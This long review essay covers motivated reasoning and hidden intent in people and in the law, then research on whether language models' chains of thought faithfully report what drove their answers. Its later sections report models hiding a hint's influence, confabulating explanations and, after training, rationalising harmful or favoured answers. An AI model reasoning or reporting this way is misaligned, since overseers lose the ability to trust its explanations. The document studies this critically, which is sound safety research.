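In 1979 Melvin Snyder and colleagues published experiments that varied whether participants had an excuse, instead of what they stood to gain. Participants chose which of two screens to sit at, one beside a disabled person and the other beside someone who wasn't disabled. If both screens showed the same film, sitting away from the disabled person would have looked like avoidance. When the films differed, participants could say they preferred the other film, and many more sat away from the disabled person. The researchers varied which film played on which side, so a general preference for one film can't explain the change.

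As in the hidden-payoff experiment, this is evidence about the group, since any one participant may truly have wanted to see the other film.

An excuse doesn't always lead people to avoid someone with a disability. *The Effects of Effort on Helping the Physically Disabled* compared how much people helped a disabled person, who depended completely on others to finish a task, with how much they helped a person who wasn't disabled. Both got similar help when helping was easy. When helping took a lot of effort, which might have served as an excuse to refuse, the disabled person got significantly more help. Refusing someone who depends on you is harder to justify than choosing a different film, so this result limits Snyder's finding more than it contradicts it. Repeating the film experiment now would be useful because attitudes to disability may have changed since 1979.

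### Does intent require awareness?

Suppose the father's threats pass every test for a motive and he still sincerely denies it. Did he intend to threaten his son?

Soares defended a strong presumption of good intentions in an essay that Hoffman quotes at length in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*. He wrote that being able to expect good intentions from the people one talks to is a valuable public good, and compared attacks on people's intentions to "burning the commons". He argued that in small communities with high trust, almost everyone is almost always trying to do good as they see it, though he didn't claim that good intentions lead to good results. People in these communities may also have instincts that push them towards status and popularity, but he didn't think this made them poor allies, any more than a liking for money or good food would. He also thought it much worse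 to lose trust in someone's aims than in their judgement.

Hoffman replied that this leaves out a large middle ground between plotting harm and causing it by accident. His example is a company that shows customers two versions of an advertisement, keeps whichever sells more, writes new variants of it, and repeats the process without asking why customers respond. If the company sells a skin cream, "may help" might lose to "helps", which might then lose to "works overnight". The company never decides to lie, but it picks claims by how well they sell, not by whether they are true. Since most possible claims are false, Hoffman expects the process to end in false ones.

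The process in the example can get around obstacles. If a regulator bans the word "overnight", the company's next round of testing may well settle on "by morning". How far the process drifts from the truth depends on what customers can check. People who buy an umbrella find out quickly if it leaks, so false claims about umbrellas should lose sales sooner than false claims about skin.

Hoffman criticised several charitable organisations for misleading communication, and reports that people often answered by assuring him that they had never held a secret meeting to plan lies. He thinks this misses the point, because outsiders can observe what an organisation tells the public and whether it is misleading. He also argues that a community that waits for unambiguous proof of bad intent makes itself vulnerable to people who distort the truth, and should expect to see more such people.

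One of his arguments is less convincing. He suggests that bad faith isn't rare, because people are quick to suspect it and evolution should have given them accurate social intuitions. But a reader pointed out that trusting a swindler can be ruinous, while suspecting an honest person usually does less damage. If so, natural selection could favour people who see several times as many swindlers as there are.

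### Algorithmic intent

Davis goes further than Hoffman and proposes calling motives of this kind "algorithmic intent", meaning the goal implied by how a system's behaviour is optimised, whether or not the system is conscious of it. He thinks it makes sense to attribute a goal when doing so makes behaviour easier to predict than working through the mechanism in detail. On his view, the father can have algorithmic intent to threaten his son without conscious intent.

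One of his examples comes from *The Elephant in the Brain*, by Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson. Primates groom dirt and parasites from each other's fur, but they spend more time on it than hygiene requires, and they mostly groom others instead of themselves. Across species, grooming time is related to the size of the social group and not to the amount of fur. These facts make more sense if grooming also builds alliances. An observer who assumes that it does can predict a primate's behaviour better, even if the primate doesn't know this.

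A reader objected that this definition is too broad. Pale skin helps people make vitamin D in weak sunlight, but nobody would say that a pale man intends to get more vitamin D. Another reader answered with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as an agent with goals. On this reading, algorithmic intent applies only where talk of goals makes the behaviour simpler to describe. Attributing goals to a man's skin doesn't help predict its colour, but knowing what the father wants from his son helps predict when he will shout.

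A more serious objection is that the word "intent" carries blame. Alexander Gordon-Brown, commenting on Hoffman's essay, said that widening the definition of a strongly negative word while keeping its associations is a basic rhetorical trick. He also wanted a term for people who deceive on purpose, such as an insurance salesman who knowingly sells a customer something useless. If "bad intent" covers both the salesman and the company testing advertisements, the difference between them becomes harder to state.

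Davis accepts that people might use his vocabulary to make bitter accusations that are hard to refute. He answers that someone who wants to describe the world accurately should choose whichever words describe it most briefly, whatever the social effects. That standard is too strict, because a short word that readers regularly misunderstand doesn't save much if the writer has to keep correcting them. The adjective in Davis's term "algorithmic liar" helps as long as people keep it, but in an argument they are likely to hear only "liar".

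The parties disagree less if they separate prediction from blame. Whether the father is aware of what he is doing may not matter for predicting if he will threaten his son again, but it often matters for deciding how to respond. A father who has never noticed the pattern may change when someone shows it to him, while one who planned his threats already knows about it.

### Enemies and malefactors

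By 2023 Soares had come closer to Hoffman's position. *Enemies vs Malefactors* discusses Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange and a major supporter of charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. People in the movement argued over whether he had cynically used it to improve his reputation or had meant well but acted recklessly.

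Soares suggested that neither description fits most people who exploit a community. They usually tell themselves that their conduct is justified, and often sincerely try to live by the values they profess, while still moving towards whatever the community can give them. He proposed calling such people "malefactors" if they repeatedly cause harm, and keeping "enemy" for those with explicit ill intent. He argued that communities should defend themselves against malefactors whatever their intent. He would treat debates about someone's malice as recreation, unless that person is a documented spy or similar.

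This avoids adding blame to an existing word, but "malefactor" is hardly neutral, and one reader warned that the label could encourage witch hunts. Soares also admitted he didn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without hurting innocent people.

The cyclist's case shows why mental states still matter. His team needed to stop his behaviour either way, but learning that he was confused also showed them that they had done too little to explain their norms to newcomers. Another reader described a colleague who tried to help people think better and kept hurting them. He corrected each mistake, then hurt people in a new way. It made sense to tell him to stop altogether, but the harm didn't obviously benefit him, so the pattern was better evidence of poor judgement than of a hidden motive.

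### What the law asks

Criminal courts have to take the question of malice seriously, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. A lawyer commenting on Hoffman's essay explained the four levels of culpability in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. The landlord in this table is an invented example.

| State of mind | A landlord whose boiler leaks poisonous gas |
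|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants the gas to harm the tenant. |
| Knowledge | He only wants to avoid the repair bill, but is almost certain that the gas will harm the tenant. |
| Recklessness | He knows there is a substantial risk and unreasonably ignores it. |
| Negligence | He isn't aware of the risk, but should be. |

The levels mostly concern what the landlord expects to happen, and his motive for skipping the repair is the same in the last three rows. Now suppose the tenant complains of headaches, and the landlord, who doesn't want to pay for a new boiler, persuades himself that she is drinking too much coffee. If he sincerely sees no risk, he is negligent at most. More serious crimes generally require a more culpable state of mind, so self-deception can reduce what he is guilty of, much as a sincere denial reduced the penalty in the rule-breaking example.

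The landlord still has to persuade the court that he was sincere. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that American courts ordinarily infer intent from circumstances and conduct. If the landlord had bought a gas detector for his own flat on the day of the tenant's first complaint, a jury would have good reason to doubt his story about the coffee.

Hoffman had written that mens rea, the legal term for a guilty mind, "is not really a thing". The lawyer disagreed, since prosecutors have to prove it. Hoffman then clarified that courts judge conduct by what a reasonable person could have known, and don't examine minds directly. This describes negligence well, but the other three levels of mens rea (purpose, knowledge and recklessness) depend on what the defendant actually wanted or knew, even if a jury can only infer it.

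Contract law comes closer to Hoffman's view. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Gervais and Nay discuss, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that it was a joke. The court judged his intent by what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing intent to them. The makers of the skin cream could therefore be held liable even if no single employee had planned to mislead anyone.

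Wilful blindness, the legal term for some kinds of strategic ignorance, is a harder case. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a subsidiary of Global-Tech copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and then hired a lawyer to check for patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. The subsidiary later said it hadn't known SEB held a patent. The Supreme Court ruled that wilful blindness can count as knowledge if the defendant believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

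This test is demanding. The landlord might meet it if he was fairly sure that the boiler leaked and cancelled an inspection so that nobody could tell him. Someone who merely never gets round to asking probably wouldn't. The self-deceived landlord who blames the coffee probably wouldn't either, because he doesn't believe that a leak is likely. Someone who has seen the evidence and explained it away may therefore have a better defence than someone who deliberately avoided it.

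### Blame for not finding out

In *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) review research in which people outside court also blamed the wilfully ignorant less than those who knew about the harm, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. They suggest that observers draw three kinds of conclusion from a person's choice not to find out.

Observers may infer that a wilfully ignorant person already suspected something. In experiments, participants thought that wilfully ignorant people knew more about their part in a crime than people who were ignorant by accident. A vague suspicion can be enough for blame, even if nobody can say exactly what the person suspected.

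Observers also judge what the person would have done with the information. Participants in one experiment read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product. If she had chosen not to learn about the harm, they thought it more likely that she would have launched the product even if she had known. When the experimenters told participants what she would have done, whether her ignorance was deliberate had less effect on how much they blamed her. People also gave less blame when the information was costly to get, since the cost was another reason not to look.

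Finally, observers judge defendants' character by whether their ignorance was wilful. In another experiment, they expected wilfully ignorant defendants to steal if given money to divide, and unsuspecting defendants to share it equally.

Kirfel and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether blame works through these three routes. The judgements seem sensible on average but can be unfair to individuals. Some legal theorists think a wilfully ignorant wrongdoer is as guilty as a knowing one only if they would have done the same thing with full knowledge. A rough estimate from the hidden-payoff experiments is that four in ten people who avoid the information would not have been selfish if they had known it, so an observer who assumes that all of them would have been is wrong about those four.

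### Suspecting too much

Some psychological research suggests that people may assume the worst about others' motives. In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) gave 323 people stories about characters with one good and one bad reason for the same plan. In one story, a politician wants to hire a computer engineer both because he needs work and because he could send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about the date of the vote. The engineer refuses to send the messages, so the politician can either give him ordinary work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. Participants predicted her choice, said what they would prefer to do themselves, and rated how good or bad each motive was.

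The researchers also accounted for how extreme the motives were. If someone wants to end world hunger and mildly annoy a colleague, everyone will expect ending hunger to come first, whatever they think of people in general. Even then, participants tended to expect characters to act on the motive that participants rated as worse. They also expected characters to behave worse than the participants themselves would.

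The larger study, which was registered in advance, had 967 participants and used 12 stories, including the original four. The tendency to expect the worse motive appeared again in the original four stories, but not in the eight new ones or across the whole set. Walmsley and O'Madagain think this is because the good motives in the new stories were more extreme than the bad ones, which may have cancelled out the bias. That is possible, but they added this analysis after seeing the results. They also had to exclude 41 per cent of the responses, mostly because people failed attention checks or took the test more than once.

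"Fallacy" seems too strong for the results. A fictional politician has no true main motive, so nobody can say the participants got it wrong. The original stories also included a man who planned to rob a pensioner while buying a present for his neighbour. Most people never consider robbing a pensioner, so it may be reasonable to expect the worst of someone who does. The tendency to expect others to behave worse than oneself is more reliable, because it appeared in both studies, but it could come from flattering oneself or from suspecting others.

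Even a modest bias matters when there is little evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten has a hidden motive that makes 90 per cent of their errors convenient, while half of everyone else's errors are convenient by luck. After one convenient error, the chance that the person has the motive is about 17 per cent. After five in a row it is 68 per cent, and after ten it is 98 per cent. An observer who assumes that half of all people have the motive would put the chance at 64 per cent after one convenient error.

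These figures depend on counting every error. If the person has made ten errors and the observer remembers only the five convenient ones, the observer will arrive at 68 per cent when the correct figure is below 0.1 per cent. Accusers can have hidden motives too, and the same questions help to identify them. An accuser who usually finds hidden motives in rivals and honest mistakes in friends, and keeps doing so after others point it out, probably has a hidden motive.

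## Does a language model's written reasoning show what drives its answer?

Experiments like the stocking study are easier to run on a language model, because a researcher can ask it the same question many times, with and without a particular sentence. If the sentence changes the answer, the researcher can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reports the factors that produced the output. A chain of thought can be sensible and still be unfaithful if it leaves out something that decided the answer. This matters because people already rely on chains of thought. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used them. The model classified about 22 per cent as having a central claim that depended on the chain being faithful.

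### Two routes from prompt to answer

The prompt is all the text that a model receives, including the question. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two ways the prompt can affect the answer. It can shape the written reasoning, which then shapes the answer. It can also affect the answer directly, because the model can still draw on the prompt while it answers.

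Writing P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, they ask three things of a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain makes the answer predictable, so H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If someone who reads the chain still finds four options equally likely, it is 2 bits. If the chain clearly leads to option B, it is close to 0.
- **Completeness:** for someone who has the chain, the prompt is no further help in predicting the answer, so I(P; A | C) is about 0. I is the information that the prompt adds.
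- **Necessity:** changing the chain would change the answer. Nobody can tell this from a transcript, because it takes an experiment.

Suppose the prompt includes a note that the answer key lists B. If the model's written reasoning reaches C but the model answers B, the reasoning is incomplete, because the note affected the answer directly. If the reasoning supports B but the model would still answer B with the reasoning deleted, the reasoning is sufficient but unnecessary.

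A third possibility is that the note leads the model to write a bad argument for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. This meets all three conditions because all of the note's influence passes through the chain, yet a reader never learns about the note. Similarly, the reason the businesswoman gave for taking out her loan left out her wish to succeed.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a faithful chain of thought identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, but needn't record every internal computation. This standard is closer to what most readers want from an explanation.

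Jia and colleagues estimated their three properties by blocking a model's access to the prompt or the chain while it answered, and by measuring how sensitive the answer was to tiny changes in either. They checked the measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged that the chain acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The two models came in the same order on the sensitivity measures, but in the reverse order on the measure of necessity that blocked access to the chain. Comparing only two models is a weak check, because a useless measure would have an even chance of ordering them correctly.

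### The hint test

Most claims about unfaithful chains of thought come from experiments with planted hints. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always appeared in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The chains of thought justified these answers without mentioning the order, just as shoppers explaining their choice of stockings never mentioned the stockings' position.

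Later versions use a sentence as the hint. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and a researcher then asks each one again, adding that a professor favours an option it didn't choose. The model switches to the professor's option on 240 questions, and its written reasoning mentions the professor on 60 of those. The faithfulness score is 60/240, or 25 per cent.

Some answers might have switched without the hint, because models often choose their words partly at random. The researcher can estimate how many by asking all the questions again without it. If 40 answers move to the professor's option this time, about 40 of the 240 switches are probably due to chance. If none of those 40 chains mentions the professor, the score becomes 60/200, or 30 per cent.

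The score doesn't cover the other 760 questions, where the hint may have made an answer more likely without changing the outcome. It also depends on what counts as mentioning the hint. A model might bring up the professor's suggestion in its reasoning only to dismiss it, then give the same answer for what look like independent reasons.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025.

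Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that define them, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Excluding one kind of hint that reordered the options, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain of thought depended on the hint, and also graded the chains with a second method that combined keywords with a panel of three other language models.

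| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags list it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

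By Claude's count, the models' scores ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size explained little of the difference. Two models of the same size, 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

These scores probably overstate how often chains of thought reveal ordinary influences. A wrong hint tends to conflict with the model's own working, so the model often has to address it in the chain. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

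### How much depends on the grader?

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test. In Young's test, it scored 74.8 per cent as measured by Claude and 94.8 per cent as measured by the keywords and panel. Young attributes the difference from the earlier result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Both graders assessed the same cases, so the gap between Young's two figures comes only from the grading. The keyword method counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained a phrase such as "professor believes", while Claude judged whether the chain relied on the professor. As a result, the professor hint ranked as the most openly acknowledged under the keyword method and the second least under Claude. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by keywords and panel, at 98.9 per cent, but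 seventh according to Claude, at 68.3 per cent.

Young compared the graders with each other but did not check them against human judgements. Chains without a keyword went to the panel, which received at most 4,000 characters of each. That is roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and one model's typical chain had 3,818 tokens, so an acknowledgement could easily have been in the part the panel did not receive.

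A grader can agree with people most of the time and still be bad at identifying which chains mention a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) report that their grader agreed with human annotations 80 per cent of the time, but that only 36 per cent of the chains it flagged as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and that it found only 31 per cent of the chains that did. If all three figures describe the same sample, then about 16 chains in every 100 mentioned the hint. The grader found five of them, missed 11 and wrongly flagged nine others. A grader that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with people 84 per cent of the time.

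Scores also depend on which text someone reads, because many models write long reasoning and then a short answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to that hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in the reasoning in 93 per cent of cases but in none of the 819 answers.

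This is good evidence that someone who reads only the answers will miss most mentions of a hint, but much weaker evidence that models suppress what they "know", as the title suggests. The prompts asked for exactly one option, and a single-letter reply has no room to mention a hint. The word list also included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by accident in a reasoning chain of several thousand words than in a brief answer.

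### Does the chain do any work?

A different kind of test alters the chain and ignores whether it mentions anything in particular. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, lists four such tests from a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues:

- Ask for the answer without the reasoning, and see whether it stays the same.
- Insert a mistake into the chain. If the model relies on the chain, the answer should often change.
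- Reword the chain without changing its meaning, which should leave the answer alone.
- Replace the chain with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the chain.

Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found large differences between tasks in how far the chain determined the answer.

Mehta applied the first test to newer models, using 100 school maths problems. When asked for only the answer, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer as with written reasoning in 46 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 73 per cent, Gemini-3-flash in 74 per cent and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 56 per cent. These figures need checking, because the share of Claude's reasoning chains that changed the answer rose from 27 to 89 per cent when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. All the chains came from the same model with the same instructions, so sampling more of them shouldn't triple the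 average. A fault in the measurement seems more likely than a change in how the model reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava used the filler test to challenge the hint test. They gave three small models, with three to eight billion parameters, hints from a professor, hidden tags, or black squares marking an option. At least 80 per cent of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. But when the researchers replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one, so chains that left out the hint could still affect the answer.

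They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the chain. In an invented example, the model gives the professor's option a 10 per cent chance when it sees the plain question and the chain it wrote for that question. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises the chance to 30 per cent, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint and inserting the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the chance from 10 to 35 per cent, an indirect effect of 25 points. The inserted chain never mentions the professor, so it must favour the professor's option in some other way.

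With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. Hidden tags mostly affected the answer directly, while black squares mostly affected it through the chain of thought. With the tags, the chains of thought of a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, had the opposite effect and made the hinted answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any explanation has to compress what happened inside the model. They are right that such a chain can affect the answer. But someone who wants to know whether the professor's opinion decided the answer gets an argument that hides that opinion's role, and the argument is more misleading because it does affect the answer. Jia and colleagues' three conditions do not rule out this case.

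Another part of their evidence is less convincing. They sampled many chains per question and counted a success if at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the success rate rose to nearly 90 per cent with 16 chains, which they take as a sign that a single chain lacked room to mention everything. But the rate would also reach 89 per cent if each chain independently had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally sees only one chain. They reply that the rate hardly rose for the tags and squares, but it wouldn't rise much if a single chain almost never mentioned those.

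### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In some cases, a model's answer seems to be fixed before most of its reasoning appears. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from points partway through their written reasoning. The first used a probe, a small separate program that predicted the answer from activity inside the model. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The third had another language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

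On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the early answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader became accurate only later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this difference with a score that is near 0 when the reader's accuracy rises at the same rate as the probe's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

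On a question about what people had meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with over 90 per cent confidence before the chain of thought began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout.

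In another case, the reasoning did seem to change the answer. A question about Python had one answer in version 2 and another in version 3. The probe predicted the version 2 answer until step 38, when the difference between the versions came up in the chain. Both the chain and the prediction then changed.

Boppana and colleagues found that moments like this, when a chain backtracks or includes a realisation, appeared in about 2 per cent of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5 per cent otherwise. This difference is less clear-cut than their statement that such moments occur almost exclusively in chains where the prediction shifts a lot. The change in the written reasoning sometimes came before the internal change and sometimes after.

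The experiment mainly shows that the chain doesn't reveal the answer as soon as the answer becomes predictable, which needn't involve the pretence that "theater" suggests. The reasons in the chain could still be the ones that drove the answer, just as a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance may afterwards list exactly the signs she recognised. The extra steps could also be a check that rarely finds a mistake. Still, a chain that reads as if the model is looking for an answer is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is.

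A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others, who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That explanation came after the answer, so it is closer to human confabulation than to a chain of reasoning written beforehand.

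### Which steps matter?

Even if a chain of thought affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which part matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives two steps from one model's attempt at a geometry problem. In the first, the model suggests that the problem setup may contain an error and proposes checking again. Later, it suggests an error in the coordinates of point A. Both steps look like ordinary self-checking, but only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, raising it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

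To measure this, Du and colleagues stopped a chain of reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. If 26 of the 50 completions reach the original answer when the chain stops just before a step, and 47 do when it stops just after, the step's "advantage" is 42 percentage points. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 points. They tested three small Qwen3 models, mostly on maths, using 1,800 responses from each. In the test described next, only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential.

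Other language models then tried to pick out the important steps by reading the chain. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training models for the task helped. On chains that ended in a wrong answer, the trained models reached about half of the maximum, perhaps because the decisive step was often just the statement of the answer. On chains that ended in a correct answer, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

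A step can be necessary even if its advantage is low. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a long logical expression. If the model would write the same intermediate result every time, its chance of success is the same before and after writing it, though the model might fail if it left the result out.

This also weakens another of their conclusions. They found that larger models, and models allowed to reason at length, much more often had a high chance of success from the first step. They infer that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But they calculated that chance from completions that included the rest of the reasoning. A person who is good at long division has an excellent chance of getting the right answer before starting a problem, but doesn't know the answer yet. Boppana and colleagues cut the chain short, which is a better test of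 whether the answer is already available.

Du and colleagues also combined their method with the hint test, using 100 stories about whether someone had behaved badly. A cue suggesting that the person was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37 to 95 per cent. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step was 58 per cent without the cue and 15 per cent with it. A chain can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the cue, even though none of its steps changes which answer the model is likely to give.

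### When the task needs the chain

In 2025, a group at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and another led by Scott Emmons defended chains of thought against the more pessimistic readings of this research. Both argued, in Du and colleagues' summary, that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform the task. For example, if a model can't multiply two long numbers without writing out the steps, those steps have to appear in its written reasoning.

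The hint experiments are weak evidence against this view. A model can copy a professor's answer without any reasoning, so these experiments select cases where the chain is optional. The results on question difficulty mostly support the view. On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's chains revealed its answers at about the same rate as the probe, though GPT-OSS-120B's still lagged. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost every response to the hardest maths problems, and in fewer responses to easy ones.

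But they also found that even on maths problems where some steps clearly mattered, other models could rarely identify those steps from the text. The steps an answer depends on may therefore be in the chain of thought but hard to pick out.

A model may also need to write out a calculation without needing to write out its motive. Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and the prompt mentions that the chief executive likes the first. The comparison may be too long to do without written reasoning, so the model writes out the prices and delivery times. But the chief executive's preference might also lead it to assume that the second supplier's prices will rise, and it can write down that assumption without mentioning the preference. Every figure in the reasoning would affect the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why the model assumed a price rise. To find out, someone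 would have to run the comparison again with the chief executive's preference removed or reversed.

The tasks that require a chain of thought also vary by model. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on the same MMLU questions, and the larger models' answers were generally easier to predict from the start. A developer who has shown that one model can't do a task without its chain of thought would have to repeat the test on the next model before relying on that model's chain of thought.

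## Can training teach a model to rationalise what it is rewarded for?

In the supplier example, a researcher can delete the sentence about the chief executive and see whether the recommendation changes. This test doesn't work if the preference comes from training, because no sentence in the prompt contains it. If reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, a model can score well even if the reasoning before the answer is false.

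In an example with invented numbers, a developer rewards a model whenever it recommends the riskier of two investments. Half of the model's responses compare the odds carefully, and a quarter of those recommend the riskier investment. The other half use slanted arguments, such as dwelling on the best possible outcome, and three quarters of those recommend it. If each style becomes more common in proportion to how often it earns the reward, slanted arguments rise from 50 per cent of responses to 75 per cent after one round, 90 after two and 96 after three. The developer doesn't need to read any of the arguments for this to happen, just as Hoffman's advertisers didn't need to ask whether a claim was true.

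The same process can favour good reasoning. If careful responses earned the reward 90 per cent of the time and slanted ones 30 per cent, the share of careful responses would rise from 50 to 75 per cent in one round. Developers hope for roughly this with maths problems, where a bad argument usually leads to a wrong answer.

### Training against principles

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens when a model's training conflicts with instructions it receives later. They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, each on a different task. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests, such as for instructions on robbing a bank. They trained two others to choose between a safe option and a risky one, with one copy trained towards each. The last two chose between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later, again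 with one copy trained towards each.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers trained it to imitate the response with the highest score and avoid the one with the lowest, and went through the prompts ten times. On the choice tasks, a response scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The score ignored the quality of the reasoning, but the model still learned from the reasoning because it was part of the response it imitated. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated how fully the response complied, from 1 to 10.

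The researchers then tested each copy on about 60 new prompts, this time adding a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed its training. For example, the copy trained to recommend immediate benefits had to favour long-term ones. The copy trained on harmful requests had to consider the user's intent and the risks of answering.

Copies trained for longer followed these principles less, and reinterpreted them or played them down more in their reasoning. One response justified writing a racist essay on the grounds that it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Another recommended an immediate benefit over a larger later one, partly because the larger one might not be needed in a year.

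The copies trained towards safe choices and those trained towards risky ones each defended the option their training had favoured, although their principles supported the opposite choice. They had started as the same model, so their training is the most likely reason for the difference. This resembles the manager who praises experience when her nephew has it and degrees when her niece has one.

To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 responses from the eighth round of one task. The two ratings were within one point of each other on 46 responses, including 27 exact matches. On one response, one rating was 1 and the other was 5. When scores were grouped into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and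 1 is perfect agreement.

That is good agreement, but Gemini was given both the principles and the reasoning, so it could usually predict when a response would reach a forbidden answer. If it marked those responses as motivated for that reason alone, its ratings would rise during training in much the same way. A human rater could make the same mistake. A better check would include forbidden answers reached by good arguments and permitted answers reached by bad ones.

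The prompts may also have encouraged rationalisation. On the choice tasks, the researchers asked the model which answer it thought was correct before it worked through the principles. When they just told it to follow the principles, it complied more often, but on most tasks compliance still fell as training went on. They ran each experiment only once, and every training example rewarded the unwanted behaviour. They don't know what would happen if only 5 per cent did, which would be closer to how the behaviour might be rewarded by accident in ordinary training.

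Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, because a chain of thought could accurately record how a model reached its answer even if training had biased that process. They also found that a small model checking the responses was more easily misled when it could read the reasoning.

### Was the answer settled in advance?

If a model argues for an answer it has already settled on, there might be signs of this inside the model before it writes anything. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looked for such signs in three small models. It used planted hints, as in the hint test, rather than training motives into the models, so its results are about rationalisation in general and not rationalisation produced by training.

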